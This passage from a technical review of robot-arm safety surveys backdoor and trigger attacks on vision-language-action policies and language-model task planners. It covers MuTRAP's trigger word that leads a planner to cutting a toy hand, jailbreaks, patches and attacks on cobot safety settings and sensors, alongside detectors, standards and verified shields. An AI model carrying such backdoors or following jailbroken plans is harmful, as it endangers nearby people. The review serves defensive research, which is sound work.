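| Success without the trigger, clean policy | 94.2% | 76.5% |
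| Success without the trigger, backdoored policy | 94.9% | 79.6% |
| Original task failed, trigger present | 100% | 98.9% |
| Attacker's task completed, trigger present | 97.0% | 58.4% |

A developer who tested the backdoored policies without the box would have found nothing wrong. With the box on the table, the arm controlled by π0 almost always moved it to where the attacker had chosen instead of following its instruction. A classical planner can fail to reach its goal or hit something on the way, but it does not replace the goal with another and carry that out competently.

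The trigger can be small. A packet of biscuits shrunk to a tenth of its normal length, width and height worked about as well as a trigger as the full-sized one. But the policy usually responded only to the trigger size used in training, so a random object is unlikely to set off the backdoor.

GoBA was originally tested only in simulation, but Li and colleagues tried a similar backdoor on their Franka arm, poisoning 4 percent of the recordings. The trigger was a blue cube and a special word in the instruction. The arm completed the attacker's task in 50 percent of trials with the trigger, and its normal task in 60 percent of trials without it. The attacker's tasks were harmless ones, putting a piece of fried chicken on a plate or in a bin. Another backdoor, TabVLA, was meant to open the gripper whenever the trigger appeared. It worked in 20 percent of trials, making the arm drop what it was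 carrying.

Inspecting the scene or the training data does not catch every backdoor. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the arm's starting posture as the trigger, so nothing unusual appears in the scene. *FlipVLA* (2026) needs no poisoned recordings because it changes selected bits of the finished model in storage or memory. This is much harder than publishing a poisoned data set, since the attacker needs full knowledge of the model and a way to alter it.

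### The robot that cut a toy hand

The best-known of these attacks drew press attention in October 2026. In *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, Koetsier (2026) reported from the robotics conference IROS that a single word had made a robot attack a mock human hand with a knife, and that the method worked almost every time "across various robot models."

The paper behind this report is *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025). Its robot was a UR5e arm on a wheeled base, not a humanoid, and its attack targets a task planner rather than a vision-language-action (VLA) policy. A task planner is a language model that breaks an instruction into steps, such as finding an apple, picking it up and putting it on a board. Other software turns each step into motion.

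Robots often share one large language model on a server. To adapt it to a kitchen, for example, an engineer trains a short set of numbers called a soft prompt, which the robot sends with each instruction. Al Nahian and colleagues put the backdoor in the soft prompt and left the shared model unchanged. They chose the trigger words with an optimisation method, because planners trained with hand-picked words misbehaved after almost any unfamiliar word. With ten hand-picked triggers, harmless words set off the attack up to 72 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent with optimised triggers.

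The researchers tested two triggers on each of seven language models. The models wrote all the malicious steps in 97 to 100 percent of cases with a trigger, and behaved normally in at least 99 percent of cases without one. These are the success rates in the press report, and they count the models' written plans, not motions by different robots.

Written plans often fail when carried out. In a household simulator, harmless plans succeeded on average 37 to 69 percent of the time before the attack, depending on the model, and 45 to 71 percent after it. A malicious plan could fail for the same reasons.

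For the physical demonstration, someone asked the robot to serve an apple and added the trigger word. The planner's list of steps began normally, with putting the apple on a cutting board, but ended with grabbing a toy knife and cutting a toy hand. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* shows one malicious run and one normal run on the real robot. The malicious run shows that an arm can carry out such a plan, but a single filmed run doesn't establish how often the attack succeeds or how much force the arm applies to the hand.

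### Harmful instructions

An attacker who can type or speak to the robot may not need a backdoor. If the task planner is a chat model trained to refuse dangerous requests, the attacker can try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the refusal. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that led a kitchen robot's planner to suggest putting a mobile phone in a kettle.

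VLA policies learn to imitate demonstrations, and demonstrators who always carry out the instruction give no examples of refusing. Unless the developer adds such examples, an attacker can simply ask for a harmful action, though the arm may fail to perform it because the policy has never learned the necessary motion.

Attackers can also add text that looks meaningless to a person but changes the policy's output. Li and colleagues tested one such method, RoboGCG, on LIBERO. The arm stayed still throughout 79 percent of runs with OpenVLA, 7 percent with SpatialVLA and none with π0-fast. RoboGCG is designed to produce specific wrong actions, so these figures do not measure how often it could cause a dangerous one. The differences between the policies do show that the text has to suit the policy.

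*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* scores edited instructions more informatively by separating runs where the arm reached the attacker's target from runs where it only failed the original task.

### Failed task or dangerous motion?

Researchers use "attack success rate" for all these outcomes, although the risk to a person differs greatly.

| What the researchers counted | Test | Share of attacked trials |
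|---|---|---|
| Task not completed | Printed patch, real ROKAE arm | 88% and 92% (28% and 42% without the patch) |
| Arm stayed still | Altered instruction, OpenVLA in simulation | 79% |
| Gripper opened on a trigger | Backdoor, real Franka arm | 20% |
| Attacker's task completed | Backdoor, real Franka arm | 50% |
| Attacker's task completed | Object trigger, simulation | 58% and 97% |
| Harmful plan written | Trigger word, seven language models | 97–100% |
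| Mock hand cut | Trigger word, real UR5e arm | One filmed run |

The rates above 80 percent count written plans, a box moved in simulation and failed tasks, so they do not measure physical danger. An arm that stays still is harmless at first, but it could injure someone who comes to check on it if it starts moving again. An arm that opens its gripper may drop a part on someone's foot.

A failed task can also include a dangerous motion that the score doesn't record. In simulation, Wang and colleagues found that the direction of the arm's motion usually changed by 30 to 60 degrees in the first frame after the patch appeared. After 10 centimetres of travel, that would put the gripper 5 to 10 centimetres off course, well beyond a two-centimetre clearance. Whether it would hit anyone depends on where people are standing, and the simulated scenes contained no people.

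A lower attack success rate also doesn't always make an arm safer. When Zhou and colleagues used a knife as the trigger object, the arm completed the attacker's task in only 26 percent of runs, but in another 59 percent it tried and failed to pick the knife up or put it in the right place. The knife was a poor trigger by their score, but an arm that fumbles a knife may be more dangerous to someone standing at the bench than one that puts it down neatly.

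*The Invisible Puppet Master*, an anonymous project page, has videos of attacks on several learned policies. In one task, the arm should stop when a human hand enters its workspace, but the attack keeps it moving. Videos can show that such an attack is possible, but not how often it works. They are still a strong argument against relying on a learned policy to stop the arm for a person.

To judge the danger, researchers would need to measure the arm's top speed, how close it comes to a dummy hand and the force of any contact, with and without the attack. The success rates in the table don't measure any of these.

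### When the policy keeps learning

All of these tests used a fixed policy. A manufacturer may instead keep training a policy after delivery, using recordings from the arms at work. An arm may then behave differently from how it did when an engineer reviewed it. In their survey, Li and colleagues list continuous learning across fleets of robots among the field's future tasks.

Training a shared policy on recordings from several arms gives an attacker a new way to plant a backdoor. If ten arms contribute equal numbers of recordings, one compromised arm supplies 10 percent of the data, the same share that GoBA used. That arm's owner might never see the backdoor, which could activate in another factory when the trigger object appears there.

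Fine-tuning a policy, or training it further for a particular use, doesn't necessarily remove an existing backdoor. *BadVLA* (Zhou, 2025) reports that a backdoor designed to make tasks fail survived fine-tuning, so a policy may still have a backdoor even if the new recordings used to train it are clean.

Adaptive controllers have the same basic weakness, because they also change after an engineer has approved them. But an engineer can limit a payload estimate to between 0 and 3 kilograms, since the number has a physical meaning. OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters, and no one can set a sensible limit for each, so limits have to apply to the arm's motion instead.

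Engineers can keep the running policy fixed, train a copy offline, and repeat the safety tests before installing the copy. A cryptographic digest of the approved model would reveal later changes to the stored file, including flipped bits. To catch changes in working memory, the robot would have to repeat the check while running. In the safety tests, 300 runs without a harmful motion would put the rate of harmful motions below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, but only for scenes like those tested. If no scene contained the trigger for a backdoor, the tests provide no evidence about that backdoor.

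### Checking the plan

PROTEA uses a second language model to judge a task plan before the robot carries it out. In the full version, the software first filters out objects unrelated to the plan. The second model then examines the plan one step at a time, and the software updates a record of the scene after each step. This should help with plans whose steps look harmless separately, such as pouring detergent into a glass and later emptying the glass into a coffee machine.

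Altaweel and colleagues inserted 91 kinds of harmful behaviour into ordinary household plans and tested six language models as judges of the plans. They scored each model on recall (the share of harmful plans it caught) and precision (the share of its alarms that were correct). Three of the models did worse overall when they judged each step separately than when they read the whole plan at once.

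| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Recall, whole plan | Precision, step by step | Recall, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

These judges became oversensitive. For example, they flagged a robot for throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous. If half of the test plans were harmful, Grok-3-mini's figures would mean that it wrongly flagged about 7 percent of harmless plans when it read the whole plan and 43 percent when it went step by step, a rate at which people would soon switch off the judge on a kitchen robot.

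The other three models caught only 51 to 79 percent of harmful plans when given the whole plan. Removing irrelevant objects raised their recall by up to about 30 percentage points on the harder plans, and the full version helped further. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may well do better.

PROTEA's test plans covered fire, electrical hazards, poisoning, damaged or lost property and harm to animals. They didn't cover cutting a person, so the results don't show that PROTEA would catch the MuTRAP plan, although it seems an easy case. In the demonstration on a real UR5e arm, the robot carried out a harmful plan and threw away a box of medicine, which shows the threat but not the defence. PROTEA also needs a written plan to check, which a VLA policy that goes straight from images to motion doesn't produce.

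### Looking inside the policy

For VLA policies, a detector can monitor the network's internal values instead. *TMT* (2026) describes one that learns what these values look like in normal runs and how they change from layer to layer. It raises an alarm when either pattern is unusual. The developers don't need to know the trigger, but they need recordings of runs they trust.

They trained the detector on three LIBERO tasks and tested it on the other seven tasks in the same group.

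| Backdoor | Effect of the trigger | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Disrupts the task | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | Redirects the arm to another goal | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| DropVLA | Opens the gripper | 73.6% | 0% |

The false-alarm figures give the percentage of normal runs that set off at least one alarm. GoBA is harder to detect than BadVLA because each of its movements could belong to a legitimate task. Two of the detectors used for comparison caught every BadVLA run but only 15 and 18 percent of the GoBA runs. For DropVLA, a newer name for TabVLA, the alarm came on average between five and six policy decisions after the trigger appeared, by which time the gripper might already be open.

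The developers also tested GoBA on a real WidowX arm running π0.5, with 30 runs on each of two new tasks. Their detector caught every malicious run without a false alarm, but so did a much simpler detector they used for comparison. The result is encouraging, but the test was too easy to show which detector is better.

A developer who has found the trigger can try to remove the backdoor. *TMT* describes a way to retrain the policy to act as if the trigger were not in view. Retraining raised success on the original tasks with the trigger present from almost zero to between 92 and 96 percent, and changed performance without the trigger by at most 2.2 points. The method needs examples that contain the trigger, so it can't remove a backdoor that nobody has discovered.

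Simpler defences have mostly failed. When Wang and colleagues compressed or blurred the camera images, their patch's success rate fell from 81 percent to 79 or 80 percent. Adding noise to the images had no effect on Li and colleagues' backdoor. Using a language model to check the instructions for triggers reduced the attacker's success rate from 75 to 55 percent. Putting a protective sentence before each instruction stopped the backdoor completely, but also stopped the policy from completing any normal task.

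### Checking the motion

Engineers can restore the missing collision check by placing a safety layer between the policy and the motors. The layer converts each command into a joint motion, compares it with limits on speed, position and distance from people, and shortens or blocks any motion that would break them. For example, if a policy issues ten commands a second, a command to move 10 centimetres would require a speed of one metre per second. A layer with a limit of 0.25 metres per second would cut the movement to 2.5 centimetres, whether a patch, a backdoor or an ordinary mistake had caused the command.

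This protection has an advantage over the detectors because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. Some layers also have mathematical proofs, but these hold only under their stated assumptions. In particular, the layer needs its own measurement of where people are. If it uses the policy's camera and a similar neural network, the same patch might cause errors in both the policy and the layer.

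Limits on motion cannot stop an arm from pursuing a wrong goal slowly and smoothly. An arm under GoBA could pick up the wrong box without breaking any limit on speed or distance, and an arm carrying a knife at a permitted speed can still cut someone. The layer needs extra rules for such cases, such as one that forbids the arm from picking up a blade while anyone is within reach. A rule against opening the gripper in mid-air would stop the arm from dropping parts, but it would prevent hand-overs unless a separate sensor confirmed that the receiver had taken hold.

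## Do safety functions still protect people when the rest of the robot is compromised?

Safety functions can still protect people as long as the intruder cannot also change the limits, feed the sensors false input or block the stop. A safety function runs alongside the planner and the controller without relying on either, so it can still stop the arm when both are compromised.

### Two processors and a switch

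In a typical design, two sensors on each joint report its angle to two separate processors. Each processor calculates the arm's speed and position, checks them against stored limits, and compares its results with the other's. If a value exceeds its limit or the results disagree, either processor can stop the arm through its own switch. The protection therefore still works if one sensor breaks or one switch sticks.

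Engineers distinguish three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the motor power immediately. Category 1 brakes the arm under control and then cuts the power. Category 2 brakes the arm but leaves the power on while a monitor checks that the arm stays still. Category 2 allows the quickest restart, but anyone within reach of the arm depends on the monitor.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. For all but the smallest arms, the 2025 edition requires safety functions to meet "performance level d", a reliability of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. For an arm that works 4,000 hours a year, that means a less than 0.4 percent chance of a dangerous failure each year. A lower level is enough for arms that weigh at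 most 10 kilograms, push with at most 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 millimetres per second.

### Why a failure rate does not predict an attack

The calculation behind such a rate treats failures as random. Suppose each of two channels has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing unnoticed between self-tests. If the failures are independent, both fail in about one interval in a million. But suppose an intruder raises the speed limit in a settings file that both channels read. Both compare the arm's speed with the same false limit, their results agree, and the self-test finds nothing wrong. The second channel adds no protection against this attack, however reliable its parts are.

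An intruder can also time every failure to begin while a worker is within reach of the arm. If a worker is within reach 5 percent of the time, only about one random failure in 20 begins while someone is there.

In a 2023 specification, the IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, explains that functional safety is based on the severity and probability of harm, and warns that security threats can make a safety system unable to keep a machine safe. The OPC Foundation states that its standard for sending safety messages between machines contains no measures to reduce the risk of malicious attacks. Whoever installs the system has to secure the network separately.

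### How far away is far enough?

Speed and separation monitoring has to stop the arm before a person can reach it. The smallest gap at which this works is the protective separation distance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

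S_h is the distance the person covers before the arm stops. S_r is the distance the arm covers before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for the part of the body that gets past the sensor before the sensor responds. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm.

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm approaches at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a halt.

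| Contribution | Calculation | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Person, until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Arm, before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Arm, while it brakes | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Total before margins | | 0.89 |
| Undetected sensor delay of 0.2 s | (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Total with the delay | | 1.41 |

The margins can double the first total of 0.89 metres. A scanner at ankle height detects a leg, but the person's outstretched hand may be 85 centimetres ahead of the leg. Adding this distance as C raises the total to 1.74 metres, before any allowance for measurement errors.

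The delay is dangerous because the monitor does not allow for it. If the monitor still brakes at 0.89 metres, only 11 centimetres are left when braking begins, and the arm is moving at about 85 centimetres per second when it hits the person. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) assigns a separate symbol in the calculation to the time needed to detect a worker. This is useful because an engineer then has to measure that time.

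The formula is still current. ISO (2025) published the second edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers complete robot installations, in February 2025. Hartmann and colleagues report that this edition moved the distance calculation into a binding annex. ISO 13855, the general standard for positioning safeguards, has a shorter formula, which Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855* gives as

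S = KT + D_DS + Z.

K is the approach speed and T the total stopping time, so KT is the 0.64 metres in the example. The other terms cover reaching past the sensor and extra margins. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the calculation must now include any movement of the hazard relative to the person after the sensor responds, in this case the arm's 0.25 metres. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, confirms the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. Drives and Controls also lists 2 metres per second, which would raise the total in the example from 0.89 to 1.05 metres.

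A monitor can also slow the arm gradually. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) solves the distance balance for the arm's highest safe speed. With constant braking, the result is

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h,

where v_h is the person's speed, a the arm's deceleration, T_r the reaction time and S the present gap. C here stands for all the uncertainty in the sensors. If C is zero, the arm in the example may move at 1 metre per second when the gap is 0.89 metres and at 0.52 when it is half a metre, and it must stop at 16 centimetres.

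*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a simpler rule with a laser scanner that monitors an inner and an outer field. The arm's permitted speed rises in a straight line from zero at the edge of the inner field to full speed at the edge of the outer one. With edges at 16 and 89 centimetres, this line stays below the exact limit everywhere in between, so the simpler rule makes the arm a little slower without reducing safety.

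Assuming a fixed speed for the person is overly cautious when people mostly stand still. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) points out that conservative assumptions cause unnecessary stops. The paper tests a method on a UR10e arm that uses the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest gap. But an attacker can falsify any measurement in the calculation, a weakness that a fixed worst-case speed doesn't have. If a false reading makes someone walking at 1.6 metres per second appear to move at 0.4, the system allows 16 centimetres for their movement instead of 64.

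### When contact is allowed

Power and force limiting permits contact as long as force and pressure stay within limits. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the current standard lists these limits for each of 29 body regions. It also distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the arm traps a body part, from transient contact, in which the body part can recoil.

For transient contact, an engineer converts the force limit into a speed limit. The method treats the body region as a spring with stiffness k and requires that the impact energy not compress it beyond the maximum force F_max:

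½μv² ≤ F_max²/(2k), with 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h.

m_r is the effective mass of the arm with its load, and m_h is the effective mass of the body region. The highest permitted speed is therefore F_max/√(μk).

Suppose the force limit for a blow to the chest is 280 newtons, and the chest has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The arm has an effective mass of 4 kilograms, and the mass of the part it carries is set to 1 kilogram. The formula then allows a speed of 0.84 metres per second. If the part actually weighs 6 kilograms, a blow at that speed reaches about 376 newtons, a third above the limit. The same error hardly changes the force of a blow to a free hand, because the hand is so light that it recoils in much the same way from a light arm as from a heavy one.

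A wrong payload setting can also distort the force measurement on arms that infer contact from their motor torques. If someone enters 5 kilograms for a 1.5-kilogram part, the expected load is 34 newtons too high. A monitor that should stop the arm at 140 newtons then stops it at 174 newtons when the gripper presses up against a forearm, and at 106 newtons when it presses down. A test that pushes on the gripper in only one direction could make the arm look safer than it is.

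The method also fails with sharp tools, because they concentrate force on a small area. A force of 140 newtons spread over a padded surface of 10 square centimetres produces a pressure of 14 newtons per square centimetre. On a screwdriver tip measuring 5 millimetres by 1 millimetre, the same force produces 2,800 newtons per square centimetre. Even a tenth of that force on the tip would produce 20 times the pressure that the full force produces on the pad.

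This is why the 2025 edition drops the term "collaborative robot". Hartmann and colleagues write that collaboration is now a property of the whole application, including the tool, workpiece and program. The integrator, the company that installs the robot, also has to measure contact forces and pressures. Those measurements no longer apply when someone fits another tool, or when a robot running a learned policy picks up a knife that was not in the test.

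When an arm must hold a blade, keeping it away from people protects them better than limiting its speed and torque. *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* describes an arm that has both limits and must also stay in a region above the cutting board. An attacker would then have to move that region's boundary, and whether they could depends on how well the safety settings are protected.

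### Changing the limits

*Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* (IOActive, 2017) describes an attack on the safety settings of Universal Robots' UR3, UR5 and UR10 cobots. By combining six flaws, the security firm's researchers could change the safety limits over the network, remove the virtual walls that confine the arm, and disable the emergency buttons and sensors. In their video, the arm swings wildly. The attack is strong evidence that an intruder could reach the settings. The researchers developed the demonstration with the maker's simulator and control software from the real robot, and they give no measured speeds or contact forces, so it is weaker evidence of how badly the arm would injure someone.

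IOActive's researchers also defeated a check meant to reveal such changes. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, and integrators often write the checksum of the approved safety settings on the robot so that anyone can compare it with the current value. A 32-bit checksum misses random damage to a file in only about one case in four billion. But an intruder can search for a harmful file with the original checksum, as the researchers did.

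The standard now requires checksums for safety settings and protection against unauthorised changes. A digital signature protects the settings more dependably than a checksum because producing a valid signature requires a secret key. The processor that enforces the limits should check the signature itself, since a compromised pendant could display the expected result for any file.

SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots* reported at the time that Rethink Robotics, another cobot maker, had fixed the flaws IOActive found in its products and that Universal Robots had not. The attack targeted software from 2017, so it does not show that current models have the same weakness.

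Attackers can disable a safety function that runs on separate hardware if they can reach that hardware through the robot's network. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes an attack on a factory transport robot whose safety-rated laser scanners were connected to a dedicated safety computer. That computer could cut the motor power, as a good design requires, but it was also on the robot's internal network, which anyone could enter through a wireless hotspot with a default password. The attackers replaced the computer's program so that the robot still detected obstacles but did not stop for them. They could disable the emergency stop in the same way. The manufacturer has since fixed the flaw.

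An intruder may also disable only part of a safety function. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* gives the example of a chemical reactor whose altered safety function carries out only some of the necessary actions. On a robotic arm, a stop altered in this way might lock the joints but leave the drill turning. A test that checks only whether the arm halts would miss this, so the test also has to check that the tool stops.

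Criminals also have a financial reason to attack cobots. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) presents Akerbeltz, prototype ransomware that encrypted and locked Universal Robots cobots, making them unusable. The work argues that a more aggressive attacker could disable the safety functions and hurt someone, but does not test this.

Software that proposes safety settings needs the same protection as the settings themselves. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* describes software that records where people stand and suggests zones that take cycle time and floor space into account. If someone tampered with the recordings, the software might suggest a small zone where people often walk. An engineer can guard against this by rejecting any zone smaller than the distance formula allows.

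### Hiding a person from the sensor

An attacker who can't change the limits may still interfere with the sensor that detects people. Strong light can blind a camera, and light of the right wavelength can stop a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, from detecting anything in that direction. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023) reviews such attacks on cameras and lidars, along with simulated jamming of ultrasonic sensors. A well-designed safety sensor treats a lost signal as a fault and stops the arm, so blinding it should interrupt production without harming anyone.

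False echoes are more dangerous than lost ones because the sensor appears to work. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security in humanoid robots, describes lidar attacks that create phantom objects and others that erase real ones. One attack removed about 90 percent of the targeted obstacles' points with a success rate of 92.7 percent, which was enough to hide moving pedestrians. The survey treats such attacks as relevant to any robot with the same type of sensor. They might not work on a certified industrial scanner, which may process its echoes differently, and the success rate on one lidar doesn't predict the rate on another.

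Delays are harder to notice than missing readings, since each late reading was once correct. The sensor can put a counter and a time stamp in each message, and the safety processor can reject messages that are too old. With a maximum age of 50 milliseconds, a hidden delay could conceal at most 13 centimetres of movement at the speeds in the example, and the engineer can add that to the distance. The messages also need an authentication code, or the attacker can write new time stamps. These checks miss a delay inside the sensor before it stamps the message, but a small target that moves on a known schedule at the edge of the sensor's view would reveal one.

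Some newer monitors use neural networks to find people. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes networks that locate people in the workspace so that the arm can run as fast as the rules allow. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* is about distinguishing people from other machines that enter the workspace, such as driverless vehicles. If the arm keeps a shorter distance from vehicles, it will also keep that shorter distance from a person whom the software mistakes for a vehicle. A misleading printed pattern might cause that mistake, so the network should only be able to make the arm more cautious. A simpler certified scanner can set the minimum distance for everything that moves.

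### False displays and false stops

An attack can leave every safety function intact and still draw a person into danger. If an intruder makes the pendant show that the motors are off, as Quarta and colleagues did, a worker may enter a cell protected mainly by its fence. A scanner covering the inside of the cell or locking the power off before entry would still stop the arm. A lamp wired directly to the motor supply also gives the worker a signal that software cannot change.

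An attacker can also remove protection more slowly, without gaining access to the safety function, by triggering repeated false stops. Suppose the attacker triggers five stops an hour and each restart takes two minutes. The line loses 17 percent of its working time, the operators find no fault, and someone eventually bridges the scanner or widens its limits to keep production going. BSI's *Safety of machinery* gives a similar example, in which an attack on a machine's availability ends with someone bypassing a safety function.

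Triggering the stops may be easy. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (2019) warns that a rival company could interrupt a whole factory by attacking an emergency stop implemented in software. *Not an Accident* (2026) describes an attack that needs no break-in. An ordinary user of a shared humanoid robot inserts a legitimate task before someone else's, leaving the robot in a position from which its safety filter blocks the other person's task. The attacker can look for suitable tasks beforehand in a simulation. The attack was designed for humanoids, but a robotic arm that takes instructions from several people could have the same problem.

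In a false-stop attack, an attacker triggers unnecessary stops, which lead staff to bypass the safety system. The IEC specification covers malicious actions against safety systems but excludes physical bypassing by staff, which other machinery standards address, so neither set of rules covers the whole problem. Engineers can treat a run of unexplained stops as a possible attack, record which sensor caused each one, and give operators an approved way to keep working, such as a slow mode that needs a key and ends after a set time.

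### Passwords, patches and safe exits

Nobody should have to enter a password to stop an arm that is injuring someone. *IEC 62443 4-2*, a summary of an industrial security standard, says that identity checks must not hinder local emergency actions. The usual solution is to let anyone stop the arm but only authorised people restart it or change its limits. A saboteur could then press the stop button too, but someone standing next to the arm could stop production in many other ways. Stop commands sent over the network should carry an authentication code, because a stranger could otherwise send them from anywhere.

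Checking these codes takes time, and engineers sometimes object that security will slow down a safety function. In the earlier example, each extra millisecond adds 2.6 millimetres to the protective distance, so a 5-millisecond check adds 1.3 centimetres. The delay that the check can help to expose leaves the protective distance 52 centimetres too short if it goes undetected.

An owner may put off an urgent security update for fear of having to repeat the robot's risk assessment and approval. The Universal Robots user guide, which IOActive quotes, says that after a change to any safety parameter "the complete robot system shall be considered new", so the integrator has to update both. The existing approval stays valid on paper while the owner waits, but a known flaw could let an intruder change the same parameters without approval.

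Manufacturers can make patching easier by keeping the safety software separate from the network software. An engineer can then install a network patch, confirm that the signed safety software and settings are unchanged, and repeat a short set of tests, including one of stopping time. The 2025 standard's new safety functions that limit stopping time and distance also help, because the protective distance can then be based on a certified limit instead of the patched controller's braking performance. Until the patch is ready, the owner can disconnect the robot from the network or put it behind a fence. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020) note in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* that organisations are rarely equipped to make such decisions quickly, which is a good reason to make them before a flaw becomes public.

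Cutting off an intruder can itself be unsafe. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that a robot that loses its authorisation mid-task should follow an approved exit plan, because stopping halfway can create new risks. For example, an arm holding a heavy part over a bench might first have to put it down. He recommends testing this by withdrawing authorisation at random points. But a compromised controller may not follow the plan, so the safety processor has to monitor the exit against its own limits on speed, position and time, and brake the arm if it exceeds any of them.

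Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "risk". Gleirscher and colleagues explain that safety engineers multiply the likelihood of a hazard by its severity, whereas security engineers consider the threat, the attacker's access and the value of what the owner could lose, such as a trade secret. They propose that the two groups work separately but meet at fixed points to exchange information and settle conflicts. At one meeting, the safety engineers could list every setting, sensor and message that the protective distance depends on, and the security engineers could work out who could change each one.

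Another approach, in a framework from IEC (2019), is to build a secured environment and assume in the safety analysis that it stays secure. Safety engineers then don't have to consider every possible attack, but their results depend on the environment's defences, which in the transport robot consisted of a default password. The analysis should therefore include at least one case in which an intruder already controls everything except the safety processor, its sensors and the switch to the motors.

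## Which mathematical guarantees hold against an adversary?

A mathematical guarantee holds against any adversary whose actions stay within the proof's assumptions, however clever those actions are. It no longer applies if the adversary breaks an assumption, for example by falsifying a sensor reading. The protection therefore depends on what the proof assumes and how hard each assumption is to break.

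### A stop behind every motion

A reachable set contains all positions a robot or person could occupy within a given time. Software usually can't compute this set exactly, so it computes a larger one that is guaranteed to contain it. If the arm's larger set doesn't touch an obstacle, the arm won't hit the obstacle during that time.

*Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (Holmes, Kousik and colleagues, 2020) presents ARMTD, a planner built on this idea. Each plan lasts one second. Every joint accelerates at a constant rate for the first half-second, then brakes to a standstill over the remaining half-second. During the first half, the planner looks for its next plan. If it finds a safe one in time, the arm switches to it before braking. Otherwise the arm finishes the old plan and stops. An arm that starts out safe therefore always has a verified way to stop.

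Suppose a joint is turning at 20 degrees per second and the planner is considering an acceleration a. By the time the joint has stopped, it will have turned by

20 × 0.5 + ½a × 0.5² + ½(20 + 0.5a) × 0.5 = 15 + 0.25a degrees.

If an obstacle begins 20 degrees ahead, the planner can choose any acceleration up to 20 degrees per second squared. If the planner allows one degree for tracking error, the limit falls to 16.

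For a whole arm, the software computes each joint's reachable sets before work begins. During the motion, it combines them into the volume that the links could sweep and rules out every acceleration for which this volume touches an obstacle. The sets cover whole time intervals, so the software can't miss a collision between two checks.

Holmes and colleagues tested ARMTD in simulation with six joints of a Fetch arm, on 100 tasks among 4 to 40 randomly placed boxes. The arm reached its goal 84 times, stopped safely 16 times and never crashed. The optimisation-based planner CHOMP reached 82 goals and crashed 18 times, though it ran without the separate collision check that would normally reject such plans. ARMTD took 0.27 seconds per plan on average, on a powerful graphics processor.

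On their own, 100 trials without a crash are consistent with a crash rate of up to 3 percent. ARMTD's proof rules out crashes in every scene that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee that the arm will finish its task. In seven harder scenes, the arm stopped short every time when a straight-line guide chose its intermediate goals, but it completed five when a tree-based planner chose them. Neither guide had to avoid collisions, because ARMTD checked every motion.

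The researchers also suddenly put a box, a vase and a small drone in front of a real arm, which avoided all three. A motion-capture system supplied the obstacles' positions, and no people took part.

The proof requires that the arm can stop within half a second. Stopping that quickly from the stated top speed of 180 degrees per second takes a deceleration of 360 degrees per second squared, six times the acceleration limit printed in the paper. That limit may apply only to the first half of each plan, but an engineer who reuses these settings should check the braking on the real arm.

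### A shield for an arm near people

A moving person needs a reachable set too. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) combined the two sets in a shield, which is software that passes on a command only if a verified stop can follow it. They assumed that no part of the body moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, a hand could move up to 48 centimetres in 0.3 seconds, and the arm must have stopped before the two could touch. They tested the shield in simulation with recorded human movements and a learned controller.

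The arm often has to stop when people work close to it. To reduce these stops, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) introduces SARA shield, which allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough. At every control step, the software takes the next piece of the intended motion, adds a braking motion that brings the arm to a complete stop, and computes the regions that each robot link and body part could occupy. Wherever a link's region overlaps a body part's, it checks whether the arm could trap the body part against the bench or another link. It then compares the link's energy with the limit for that kind of contact. If any check fails, the arm follows the last braking motion that passed.

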